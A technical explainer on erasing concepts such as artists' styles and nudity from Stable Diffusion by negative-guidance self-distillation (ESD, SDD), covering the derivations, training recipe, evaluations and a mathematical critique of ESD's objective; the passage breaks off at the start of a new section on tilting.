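# Erasing concepts from diffusion models by negative-guidance self-distillation

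## How does a diffusion model follow a prompt, and what would it mean to erase a concept from it?

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. Erasing a concept means changing the model's weights so that it no longer generates a chosen style, object or kind of content, such as a living painter's style or nudity. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which fine-tunes a model on the outputs of a frozen copy of itself after pushing those outputs away from the concept. A few months later, *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) proposed Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD), which trains the model to respond to the concept's name as it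 would to an empty prompt. Neither method needs training images. Both groups worked on Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download.

Both methods come down to arithmetic on a single quantity, the model's estimate of the noise in a picture.

### Removing noise step by step

Training begins with a real image $x_0$ and adds Gaussian noise to it over $T$ steps. Each step shrinks the image slightly and mixes in a little fresh noise, so that by step $T$ almost nothing else remains. Sums of Gaussian noise are themselves Gaussian, which allows a shortcut straight to any step $t$:

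$$x_t = a_t\,x_0 + \sigma_t\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $a_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are fixed numbers that set how much image and how much noise $x_t$ contains. The network receives the noisy image $x_t$, the step $t$ and the prompt $c$, and it has to guess $\epsilon$. Its guess is the noise prediction, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Training minimises the squared error:

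$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Generation reverses the noising process. A sampler starts with pure noise $x_T$, subtracts part of the noise the model predicts to get $x_{T-1}$, and repeats until it reaches a clean image.

Many different clean images could lie behind the same noisy one, so the network cannot recover the true noise. The best it can do under squared error is to predict the average. Tweedie's formula, a result from statistics, ties this average to the shape of the probability distribution: apart from a rescaling, the average clean image behind a noisy one is the noisy one shifted towards the region where noisy images are more probable. Rewritten for the noise prediction, it becomes

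$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t \mid c) \approx -\frac{\epsilon(x_t, c, t)}{\sigma_t}$$

The left side is the score, the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy image. It points towards more likely images, and the noise prediction points the opposite way, so subtracting noise improves the picture. The relation would be exact for a perfect network. It means that adding or subtracting noise predictions amounts to multiplying or dividing probabilities, and every method below relies on this.

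Stable Diffusion does all of this on a compressed version of the image, which makes it a latent diffusion model. It uses an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent and a decoder that turns the final latent back into pixels. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, which also covers version 1.4, each side shrinks by a factor of 8, so a 512 × 512 image with three colour channels becomes a 64 × 64 grid with four channels, which has 48 times fewer numbers. From here on, $x_t$ means the noisy latent, still called the "noisy image" for convenience.

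### Guidance, and guidance with a minus sign

Images sampled with only the conditional prediction follow the prompt loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance (CFG), which also needs the unconditional prediction $\epsilon(x_t, t)$, the noise prediction given an empty prompt. To train the network to make this prediction, CompVis removed the text from 10% of the examples in the last stage of training for version 1.4.

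Suppose one wants images that are both plausible in themselves and strongly recognisable as $c$. A natural choice is to sample in proportion to $p(x_t)\,p(c \mid x_t)^{\alpha}$, where $p(c \mid x_t)$ is the probability that the description $c$ fits the image and $\alpha$ sets how much the fit counts. Bayes' rule gives $p(c \mid x_t) = p(x_t \mid c)\,p(c)/p(x_t)$. Taking logarithms and then gradients, the term $p(c)$ drops out because it does not depend on the image, and the score of the new distribution is

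$$\nabla \log p(x_t) + \alpha\left[\nabla \log p(x_t \mid c) - \nabla \log p(x_t)\right]$$

Replacing each score with its noise prediction yields the guidance formula:

$$\tilde\epsilon(x_t, c, t) = \epsilon(x_t, t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon(x_t, t)\right]$$

The formula needs no separate classifier, which is why the method is called classifier-free guidance. The bracketed term is the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. With $\alpha = 0$ the prompt has no effect, with $\alpha = 1$ the formula returns the ordinary conditional prediction, and larger values extrapolate beyond it. A common setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5. When $c$ is a concept to be erased, the bracketed term is the concept direction. Newer generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity from noise to image instead of the noise. The same formula applies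 with velocities in place of noise predictions, and *Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses it in this form.

The obvious way to avoid a concept is to flip the sign. Users of Stable Diffusion do this with a negative prompt, which puts the text of the unwanted concept, $c_s$, where the empty prompt used to be:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, c_s, t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon(x_t, c_s, t)\right] = \alpha\,\epsilon(x_t, c, t) - (\alpha - 1)\,\epsilon(x_t, c_s, t)$$

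This works tolerably when the prompt and the unwanted concept differ. If the prompt is the concept, so that $c = c_s$, the two predictions in the bracket cancel, leaving $\epsilon(x_t, c_s, t)$ for every value of $\alpha$. The sampler then follows the concept's own prediction, as if guidance were set to 1. The picture may show the concept less strongly than usual, but nothing steers the sampler away from it. The prompt "sunflowers by Van Gogh" with "Van Gogh" as the negative prompt is an intermediate case, because the two predictions only partly coincide.

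Gandikota and colleagues found that using an artist's name as a negative prompt partly suppressed the artist's style. They showed 13 people five real works by an artist and one other image, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the same artist had made it. Images from unedited Stable Diffusion averaged 3.21, and even genuine works averaged only 3.85. The negative prompt lowered the average to 2.22.

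Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), by Schramowski and colleagues, keeps the empty prompt as the baseline and subtracts the concept direction as a separate term. In the notation of Kim and colleagues, with $\tilde\epsilon_{\text{CFG}}$ for the guided prediction above,

$$\tilde\epsilon = \tilde\epsilon_{\text{CFG}} - \mu \odot \left[\epsilon(x_t, c_s, t) - \epsilon(x_t, t)\right]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication, and $\mu$ is a grid of weights that SLD recomputes at each step. The weights are zero where the predictions for the prompt and the unwanted concept differ by more than a threshold, so SLD leaves images unrelated to the concept alone. A prompt that names the concept no longer cancels the baseline, but how much of the concept survives depends on the size of the weights.

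That dependence is severe in practice. Kim and colleagues generated 5,000 images from prompts of the form "<country> body" and counted those with nudity. The share was 74% for unedited Stable Diffusion, 70% for SLD's medium setting, 4% for its maximum setting, and 20% for a negative prompt. The cancellation has no effect here because the prompts do not mention nudity. When they listed twenty harmful concepts at once instead of one, the share rose to 64% for the negative prompt and 57% for SLD's maximum setting, probably because a text that covers twenty topics gives a direction only weakly related to any one of them.

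### Where the prompt enters the network

Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, divide Stable Diffusion into three parts: the autoencoder, a text encoder that turns the prompt into vectors, and a network that predicts the noise. This network is a U-Net, which processes the latent at ever coarser resolution and then works back up to the original size. Direct links between the two halves preserve fine detail. CompVis reports that the U-Net in Stable Diffusion version 1 has 860 million parameters. ESD and SDD change only weights in the U-Net.

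Besides convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions, the U-Net contains two kinds of attention layer. A cross-attention layer computes a query vector for every position in the image, and a key and a value vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt. The better a position's query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value the layer adds to that position. Stable Diffusion's text encoder, CLIP, outputs a separate vector for each token instead of one for the whole prompt, so a single word can affect a single region. Self-attention works the same way, except that the keys and values come from the other positions in the image. It keeps the parts of a picture consistent with each other and has no direct access to the text.

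Gandikota and colleagues illustrate the difference with two similar pictures of cars made from different prompts. The cross-attention layer contributed to the car only when the prompt included the word "car", while the self-attention layer contributed either way. The example comes from a single block of the U-Net, so it cannot show how cleanly the division holds for other concepts. Still, it suggests that a model may hold a visual concept in layers that the prompt does not directly affect, and that the choice of weights to train therefore matters.

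### Why change the weights?

Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker that compares each finished image with a hidden list of unwanted concepts, as DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1-4* page describes. Such a filter is simpler than editing the weights, but it is separate code that runs after the model, so anyone who has the code and the weights on their own machine can delete the call to it. Negative prompts and SLD can also be removed, because they exist only in the sampling program. This hardly matters for a company that serves images from its own computers, but it is a serious weakness in an open release, and Gandikota and colleagues make it their main argument for editing the weights.

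The other route is to remove the unwanted images from the training data and retrain the model from scratch, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Gandikota and colleagues report that this took 150,000 GPU-hours, but the model card they cite is for version 1. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* lists 200,000 hours on A100 chips, though under a heading that still reads "Stable Diffusion v1", so that figure is also uncertain. An ESD run takes 1,000 training steps on one image at a time. The filtering also didn't fully work. On a standard set of 4,703 risky prompts, Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 images with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

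Legal pressure has also grown. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars providers from marketing AI systems that foreseeably generate realistic intimate imagery of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless adequate safeguards are in place. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

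Fine-tuning normally needs examples of the right output, but no one has a picture that shows the absence of Van Gogh's style. Self-distillation avoids the need for such examples by training a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network that is a copy of the same model. To erase a concept, we compute the teacher's output under a different prompt, or alter it with the guidance arithmetic above, and then train the student to give that output when it receives the concept's name. The model also generates the partly denoised images used for training.

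Researchers have not settled on what counts as successful erasure. Kim and Qi's definition is that the model should produce no image typical of the concept when the prompt includes it. A model could meet this condition and still be able to draw the concept when the prompt is worded differently. Gandikota and colleagues make a stronger claim for ESD, that even a user with the model's weights cannot circumvent it. Their aim also differs from machine unlearning in the usual sense, which tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain known training examples, because nobody can list the images from which a model learned a concept like nudity.

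### How researchers measure erasure

Erasure studies measure whether the concept is gone and whether everything else is intact. For nudity and other harmful content, they usually use the 4,703 Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P) mentioned above, which Schramowski and colleagues assembled. Many of these prompts contain no explicit word. NudeNet scans the resulting images for exposed body parts. Gandikota and colleagues noticed that it frequently gave false alarms for male genitalia, and checked those detections by hand. Q16 detects a broader range of inappropriate images, including violence. In tests by Kim and colleagues, it flagged 24% of the images that unedited Stable Diffusion generated from I2P.

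For everything else, researchers generate images from the captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and compute up to three numbers:

| Measure | What it compares | Better |
|---|---|---|
| FID | the statistics of the generated images with those of real COCO photographs | lower |
| CLIP score | each image with its caption | higher |
| LPIPS | each image with the one that the original model draws, as a perceptual distance | lower |

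Scores on these metrics don't compare well across papers. For unedited Stable Diffusion, Gandikota and colleagues report an FID of 14.50 and a CLIP score of 0.159, while Kim and colleagues report 21.35 and 0.277. FID measures closeness to real photographs, so an altered model can score better than the original. In the nudity test by Kim and colleagues, every safeguarded model with an FID score did so. A good FID therefore does not show that the edit left the model unchanged. LPIPS measures such changes more directly, but it also penalises harmless differences, such as a dog that now faces left.

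Object erasure is tested separately, on Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes from the ImageNet collection. Gandikota and colleagues generate 500 images per class and classify them with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Accuracy should fall on the erased class and hold on the other nine. A drop on those nine is a sign of interference, meaning unwanted change in concepts that were supposed to stay. The classifier recognises 99.6% of the original model's French horns but only 15.6% of its cassette players, so a low score after erasure is much weaker evidence for the cassette player than for the horn. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still use I2P, NudeNet, COCO and a ResNet-50 classifier to test erasure on a generator very different from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

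## How does ESD train a model to avoid a concept?

Negative guidance steers a sampler away from a concept only while the sampling code includes the extra term. ESD uses the same subtraction to train new weights, so the edited model avoids the concept with an ordinary sampler. Gandikota and colleagues first specify which images the edited model should generate less often, then derive the training target from that.

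### From the aim to the training target

Let $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ be the probability that the original model, with frozen weights $\theta^*$, generates the image $x$, and let $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ be the probability that the description $c$ fits that image. ESD aims for an edited model, with weights $\theta$, that follows the distribution

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

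The more clearly an image shows the concept, the larger the denominator and the rarer the image should become. The exponent $\eta$ is the erasure strength. Suppose the original model draws two images equally often, and the description fits the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.1. The edited model should then draw the second image eight times as often as the first with $\eta = 1$, and 64 times as often with $\eta = 2$.

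A diffusion model gives no easy access to these probabilities, but it does give access to their gradients. Taking logarithms turns the fraction into a difference:

$$\log P_\theta(x) = \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta \log P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x) + \text{constant}$$

From here the steps are those of classifier-free guidance with the sign of the exponent reversed. Bayes' rule rewrites $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$, and the gradient removes every term that does not depend on $x$:

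$$\nabla \log P_\theta(x) = \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\left[\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\right]$$

Gandikota and colleagues apply this at every noise level and use Tweedie's formula to exchange each score for a noise prediction. The outcome is the negatively guided target:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}(x_t, c, t) = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\right]$$

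Everything on the right-hand side comes from the frozen model. The formula is the guidance formula with $\alpha = -\eta$, so a sampler could use it without any training. Training is still worthwhile because the trained network outputs the target in a single call whenever the prompt is $c$, with no separate program that a user could switch off.

The student's weights are fitted by least squares, as in ordinary diffusion training, except that the target takes the place of the true noise:

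$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_t,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}(x_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

This loss departs slightly from the derivation. The derivation concerns the unconditional distribution $P_\theta(x)$, whereas the loss trains the student's conditional prediction given the concept's name. Because all prompts share the same weights, this training can also change the student's predictions for the empty prompt and other prompts, and the loss has no term to prevent that.

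Gandikota and colleagues checked whether the bracketed term captures the concept by decoding it into an image. They computed this concept direction at step 10 of a 50-step sampler, multiplied it by ten and passed it through Stable Diffusion's decoder. The images for "Van Gogh", "Pablo Picasso", "church" and "garbage truck" showed recognisable patterns of the style or object. These four examples make it plausible, but don't prove, that subtracting the term removes something specific to the concept.

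### One training step

A run starts with two identical copies of Stable Diffusion's U-Net. The teacher stays frozen throughout, and the student's weights change. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The program picks a random noise level $t$ and draws a fresh grid of pure noise.
2. The student, prompted with $c$, removes noise from this grid until it reaches level $t$. The result is a partly denoised image $x_t$.
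3. The teacher predicts the noise in $x_t$ twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt.
4. The program combines the two answers into the negatively guided target.
5. The student predicts the noise in $x_t$ with the prompt $c$, and the optimiser adjusts its weights to bring this prediction closer to the target.

Only the prediction in the last item contributes to the gradient. The program treats the partly denoised image and the target as fixed numbers, so it doesn't need to backpropagate through the sampling process.

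The user supplies a word or short phrase and no images. The student generates $x_t$, and the teacher provides the training target for it.

ESD trains the student on noisy images from the student's own sampler rather than the teacher's. At the first step this makes no difference, because the two networks are identical. Later, the student's sampler passes through different noisy images from the teacher's, so training on them corrects the student's predictions on the images it will process when a user types the concept's name. However, as the student gets better at avoiding the concept, its samples show the concept less and less, so the later part of training contains few noisy images in which the concept is clearly visible. As a result, the student has had less training in moving away from the concept when something other than the prompt supplies such an image.

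Generating the inputs also takes most of the computing time. The original code uses a 50-step sampler and stops it at a random point, so each input takes about 25 steps on average. The sampler applies ordinary guidance with a scale of 3, which needs two predictions per step. Creating a training input therefore takes about 50 calls to the network, compared with three to compute the target and the student's prediction.

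### The arithmetic with two numbers

A real noise prediction for Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains 16,384 numbers, but two are enough to show what happens. Suppose that for some noisy image the teacher predicts

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) = (0.2,\; 0.5), \qquad \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) = (0.8,\; 0.1)$$

The concept direction is the second minus the first, $(0.6, -0.4)$. With $\eta = 1$ the target is

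$$(0.2,\; 0.5) - 1 \times (0.6,\; -0.4) = (-0.4,\; 0.9)$$

The unconditional prediction lies exactly halfway between the teacher's conditional prediction and the target, so the target is the concept's mirror image.

At the first training step, the student still equals the teacher and predicts $(0.8, 0.1)$. Its error is $(1.2, -0.8)$, twice the concept direction, and the squared error is $1.44 + 0.64 = 2.08$. If one update closes a tenth of the gap, the student then predicts $(0.68, 0.18)$, and the squared error falls to about 1.68. In practice, progress is much less even, because each update changes weights that affect all 16,384 numbers and all other prompts at once.

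A sampler changes the picture by subtracting some of the predicted noise, here a tenth (real samplers use more complicated coefficients). Prompted with the concept, the original model would change the two numbers by $(-0.08, -0.01)$, and a student that has fully learned the target would change them by $(+0.04, -0.09)$. With an empty prompt, the original model would change them by $(-0.02, -0.05)$. Compared with that empty-prompt change, the original model's change with the concept prompt goes $(-0.06, +0.04)$ towards the concept, and the student's goes equally far in the opposite direction.

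### Settings and code

Gandikota and colleagues use one recipe for nearly everything:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| Training steps | 1,000 |
| Batch size | 1 |
| Learning rate | $10^{-5}$ |
| Optimiser | Adam |
| Erasure strength $\eta$ | 1 in the main experiments |
| Training prompt | the bare name, such as "nudity" or an artist's name |

Adam is a standard optimiser that adapts the update size for each weight. With a batch size of 1, a whole run uses 1,000 noisy images, once each. ESD trains only the cross-attention layers to erase artists' styles (ESD-x), and the other layers to erase nudity and objects (ESD-u).

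The student trains only on the concept's bare name, such as "Van Gogh", so ESD relies on the edit carrying over to the longer prompts users write, such as "sunflowers by Van Gogh". To erase several concepts in one run, the code that Gandikota and colleagues released picks one name at random for each step. Another option, which appears in the nudity experiments below, is to use the whole list as a single long prompt.

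Their project site also offers trained weights for Stable Diffusion 1.4. One U-Net has nudity erased with ESD-u, and six others each have one art style erased with ESD-x. According to Gandikota and colleagues, these files work with diffusers, a widely used library for diffusion models. A user loads the edited U-Net in place of the original and generates images as usual. SLD, by comparison, needs a third noise prediction at every sampling step, for the unwanted concept.

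The first version of the code was a set of replacement files for the original Stable Diffusion program, and the example command in Gandikota and colleagues' instructions uses two graphics cards. The project page does not describe any later changes. According to SourcePulse's *erasing by rohitgandikota*, a third-party summary of the code repository, the newer code builds on diffusers, trains five to eight times faster and uses less memory. The summary also lists support for SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.4, although ESD-u on that model is experimental and may leave visible artefacts. It also lists an option to erase an attribute from a concept, such as the hat from "cowboy". It gives no measurements of how well erasure works with the new code.

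### Does the style disappear?

All the results below date from 2023 and concern Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model far behind the generators of 2026. The tests use ordinary prompts, with no attempt to recover the erased concept.

For art, Gandikota and colleagues chose four modern artists whom Stable Diffusion was known to imitate (Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng) and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. They collected 40 real works for each through an image search and wrote 40 prompts of the form "An image in the style of [artist]". For comparison, they also paired each of the five with a human artist or series of similar style, such as the French comics artist Jean Giraud for Kilian Eng.

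In the study mentioned earlier, the 13 participants rated the authorship of images from 1 to 5. The images came from nine groups: real works by the artist, real works by the similar artist, images from the unedited model, and two groups for each of three removal methods. Each method had one group in which it had removed the artist in question and another in which it had removed a different artist, to test for interference. Participants completed an average of 170 of the 180 planned ratings, so each group received roughly 250 ratings.

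| Method | Average rating, this artist removed | Average rating, another artist removed |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 1.12 | 2.92 |
| SLD | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Negative prompt | 2.22 | 2.44 |

Images from unedited Stable Diffusion averaged 3.21, slightly above the 3.16 for real works by similar artists, so people evidently found it hard to tell an artist from a close imitator. Even so, ESD-x images averaged only 1.12, meaning participants were almost always certain that the artist had not made them. The gap between ESD-x and the other two methods is far larger than the margins of error, which are 0.06 for ESD-x and at most 0.16 for the others.

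However, the participants were asked about authorship and did not rate quality. An image can fail that test because the style is gone, or because the picture has become worse or changed in some other way. Gandikota and colleagues judge from sample images that the content and composition of the prompt survive. The comparison also somewhat favors ESD, because they ran SLD at its medium setting rather than its maximum.

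The right-hand column shows that ESD-x disturbed other artists' styles less than SLD or a negative prompt did. This is a more modest claim than the paper's, which is that ESD does not interfere with other styles. When ESD-x had erased a different artist, the average fell from 3.21 to 2.92. With margins of 0.15 and 0.18 on the two numbers, this drop could partly be chance, but it hardly counts as evidence of no effect.

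A comparison without human raters also found that erasing one artist's style changes others. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten styles one at a time, the five above and those of five famous painters or printmakers, and used LPIPS to measure the perceptual distance between images from the original and edited models. The distance was 0.31 to 0.47 for the erased style and 0.15 to 0.26 for unrelated ones. On average, the unrelated styles changed a little more than half as much as the erased one, so the edit reached well beyond the named artist. LPIPS also counts harmless changes in layout, so this does not mean that half of each style was lost.

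### Does nudity disappear?

Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD-u on the single word "nudity" and generated one image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts, using the collection's random seeds and a guidance scale of 7.5. They then used NudeNet to detect nine kinds of exposed body part. The number of images with at least one detection fell by 83%, from 796 (about 17% of prompts) to 134 (about 3%). Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced 417 such images.

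This is good evidence that the edit works beyond its training prompt, because many I2P prompts never mention nudity. It is much weaker evidence that the model can no longer draw nudity, since 134 ordinary prompts still led to detections.

Images of everyday scenes remained usable. On 30,000 COCO captions, the CLIP score fell only slightly, from 0.1592 to 0.1585, and FID improved from 14.50 to 13.68. Gandikota and colleagues suspect that FID improved because COCO contains no nudity, so a model that avoids it produces images closer to the COCO photographs. The SLD paper reports FIDs of 16.90 at SLD's medium setting and 18.76 at its maximum. When Gandikota and colleagues ran SLD themselves, they got worse FIDs of 18.71 and 25.29.

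The comparison with SLD depends heavily on the detector. By NudeNet's counts of body parts, ESD-u removed more than SLD. But Gandikota and colleagues also counted the images that either NudeNet or Q16 flagged as inappropriate, separately for each category of I2P prompt. They included a second ESD model, trained on SLD's own list of twenty harmful concepts as one long prompt. The shares of flagged images were:

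| Prompt category | Unedited | SLD, medium | SLD, maximum | ESD-u, "nudity" | ESD-u, list of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 35% | 14% | 6% | 16% | 17% |
| Harassment | 34% | 17% | 9% | 16% | 16% |
| Hate | 40% | 20% | 9% | 25% | 17% |
| Violence | 43% | 23% | 14% | 37% | 24% |
| Shocking | 52% | 30% | 13% | 41% | 16% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 16% | 7% | 32% | 22% |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 14% | 6% | 29% | 22% |

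SLD at its maximum setting has the lowest share of inappropriate images in every row, including the sexual category. Gandikota and colleagues describe ESD in their abstract as "performing on par with" SLD, which is fairer than the paper's claim elsewhere that ESD outperforms it. ESD's advantage lies more in having the edit in the weights, and in its smaller harm to FID, than in a lower rate of inappropriate images.

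Erasing only "nudity" also cut the share of images flagged for harassment prompts from 34% to 16%, and lowered the share in every other category. This may be partly because the original images in those categories contained nudity, and partly because the edit spread to related content. The combined detector's results can't show how much each contributed.

The list of twenty lowered the share for shocking content from 41% to 16% and for violence from 37% to 24%, with almost no loss in the sexual category. So a long prompt can work as a training target for ESD, even though the nudity tests by Kim and colleagues showed that it makes a poor negative prompt.

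### Does the edit follow the words or the meaning?

A user who cannot get the Eiffel Tower by name may ask for the famous tower in Paris. Gandikota and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which the description is erased and the prompt uses the name. They trained five ESD-x models, each to erase a paraphrase such as "Parisian Iron Lady", "A famous landmark of Paris" or "The metallic lacework giant of Paris". They then used prompts that named the Eiffel Tower, such as one with a musician playing in front of it. The tower appeared in 79 of 100 images from the original model and in an average of 38 from the edited models.

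Gandikota and colleagues conclude that ESD responds to meaning and does not merely overfit to particular words. The result supports this, since none of the five phrases contains "Eiffel". A likely mechanism is that the text encoder gives similar vectors to phrases with similar meanings, so changing how the cross-attention layers treat one phrase affects the others too.

But the tower still appeared in 38 of 100 images, nearly half of the cases where the original model had drawn it. Someone who wants to block the concept would count these as failures. The paper also reports similar results, without numbers, for the more practical test of erasing the usual name and prompting with paraphrases. One landmark with an unusually well-known shape and name is too little evidence to predict how the method handles synonyms in general.

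### Erasing a single painting

ESD can also target one work instead of a whole style. Stable Diffusion has memorised some famous paintings well enough to reproduce them, and Gandikota and colleagues tried to remove Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* without removing his style.

This variant does need an image. The program adds noise to the real painting, as in ordinary diffusion training, and uses the result in place of the partly denoised image that the student would otherwise have generated. The teacher's two predictions, the target and the loss stay the same. Because every training input is now a noisy version of one picture, the student learns to steer away from that picture in particular. The painting also remains in the inputs until the end of the run, however well the student has learned to avoid it.

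In the published examples, the edited model no longer reproduced *The Starry Night*, while other pictures in Van Gogh's style and other memorised paintings changed very little. As more paintings were erased at once, memorised paintings that were not on the list changed more, as measured by LPIPS, although images of things other than art stayed nearly the same.

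## What does the objective do to the distribution the model has learned?

ESD's derivation describes a new unconditional distribution, while its loss trains only the student's prediction for the concept's name. Taken literally, the density that Gandikota and colleagues state would make Van Gogh's style rarer even with an empty prompt. But if the student fits its target perfectly and nothing else moves, the intended edit is really

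$$P_\theta(x \mid c) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}, \qquad P_\theta(x) = P_{\theta^*}(x)$$

Prompting the model with the concept's name now produces images unlike the concept, and an empty prompt should still produce the concept as often as before.

The formula also doesn't determine what happens to longer prompts such as "sunflowers by Van Gogh", which change only through the shared weights. The I2P results show that the edit spreads to other prompts, but this is an observation about how networks generalise and doesn't follow from the density.

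### What a user's sampler does with the trained prediction

Write $u$ for the frozen model's unconditional prediction and $d$ for the concept direction. A perfectly trained student answers the prompt $c$ with $u - \eta d$. Users rarely sample from that prediction directly, because they apply classifier-free guidance on top of it:

$$u + \alpha\left[(u - \eta d) - u\right] = u - \alpha\eta\, d$$

With the common guidance scale $\alpha = 7.5$ and ESD's usual strength $\eta = 1$, the edit changes the coefficient of the concept direction from $+7.5$ to $-7.5$. This push away from the concept is 7.5 times as large as in the training target. In terms of densities, the exponent on $P(c \mid x)$ is $-\alpha\eta$, which matches the derivation's $-\eta$ only at $\alpha = 1$. If the training target is $u$, as in SDD, the guidance term is zero and the user gets the unconditional prediction at every guidance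 scale.

This calculation assumes a perfect fit, and guidance magnifies any shortfall. Suppose training moves the student's prediction a fraction $f$ of the way from $u + d$ to $u - \eta d$. The coefficient on $d$ in the guided prediction is then $\alpha\left[1 - f(1 + \eta)\right]$. With $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 7.5$, a student at $f = 0.4$ still steers towards the concept, with a coefficient of 1.5. At $f = 0.5$ it gives the unconditional prediction, and at $f = 0.9$ the coefficient is $-6$. Two training runs with modestly different losses could therefore produce images that look very different to a user.

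The calculation also assumes that the unconditional prediction stays where it was, and no term in the loss keeps it there. If it drifts by $\delta$ while the conditional prediction fits its target, the guided prediction becomes

$$u - \alpha\eta\, d + (1 - \alpha)\,\delta$$

At $\alpha = 7.5$, guidance multiplies any drift in the unconditional prediction by $-6.5$. If that prediction has moved slightly away from the concept, by $\delta = -0.2\,d$, the coefficient on $d$ for the erased name weakens from $-7.5$ to $-6.2$. For an unrelated prompt whose own prediction has not moved, the same drift adds $+1.3\,d$, a push towards the erased concept. That is an extreme case, because the unrelated prompt shares weights with the empty prompt and its prediction will probably drift too. If both predictions drift by the same $\delta$, the net change is just $\delta$. The damage to other prompts therefore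 depends on how much the drifts differ, which has to be measured.

### A model whose images are single numbers

The following example comes from no paper and is plain arithmetic with bell curves. Suppose that an "image" is one number $x$. Write $\mathcal{N}(m, v)$ for a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, and let

$$P(x) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; 1), \qquad P(x \mid c) = \mathcal{N}(1,\; 0.8)$$

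The concept's images lie a little to the right of the average and vary a little less than images in general. By Bayes' rule the stated density is proportional to $P(x)^{1+\eta}/P(x \mid c)^{\eta}$. Multiplying normal densities adds their precisions (one divided by the variance), and dividing subtracts them. The precision of the result is therefore $1 + \eta - \eta/0.8 = 1 - \eta/4$, which gives

$$\text{mean} = -\frac{5\eta}{4 - \eta}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{4}{4 - \eta}$$

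At $\eta = 1$ this is $\mathcal{N}(-1.67,\; 1.33)$. At $\eta = 3$ it is $\mathcal{N}(-15,\; 4)$, whose mean is fifteen of the original model's standard deviations away from that model's average image. At $\eta = 4$ the precision reaches zero, and the curve rises without limit to the left. For any $\eta \geq 4$ the area under the curve is infinite, so it cannot be normalised into a distribution of images.

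The narrower the concept, the lower the threshold. If the concept's images have variance $v$ instead of 0.8, the density can no longer be normalized once $\eta$ reaches $v/(1 - v)$, which is 4 for $v = 0.8$ but only 1 for $v = 0.5$. In many dimensions, a Gaussian version of the stated density already fails at ESD's default strength of $\eta = 1$ if the concept's images have half the variance of images in general along any single direction. A named landmark or a single painter's style surely narrows the images far more than that in many directions. Real latents are not Gaussian, though, so the example gives no threshold for Stable Diffusion.

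*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) raises a related objection to negative guidance. The formula divides by the probability that an image contains the concept. A good classifier should give zero probability to images that clearly lack the concept, so the formula gives infinite weight to the images that should be left alone.

Both failures occur because the stated density favors some images over others even when none of them shows the concept. If $P(c \mid x)$ is one in a thousand for one image and one in a million for another, nobody would see the concept in either, yet with $\eta = 1$ the formula makes the second a thousand times more common relative to the first. Deleting the concept would change the distribution much less. If the concept accounts for 5% of the images in the example, removing that 5% leaves a mean of $-0.05$ and a variance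 of 0.96, whereas the stated density at $\eta = 1$ has a mean of $-1.67$.

### Tilting and adding noise in the wrong order

Reweighting a density by a power of $P(c \mid x)$ is called tilting. ESD's derivation tilts the distribution of finished images, but the training target applies the same formula at every noise level. This matters because tilting and then adding noise gives a different distribution from adding noise and then tilting.

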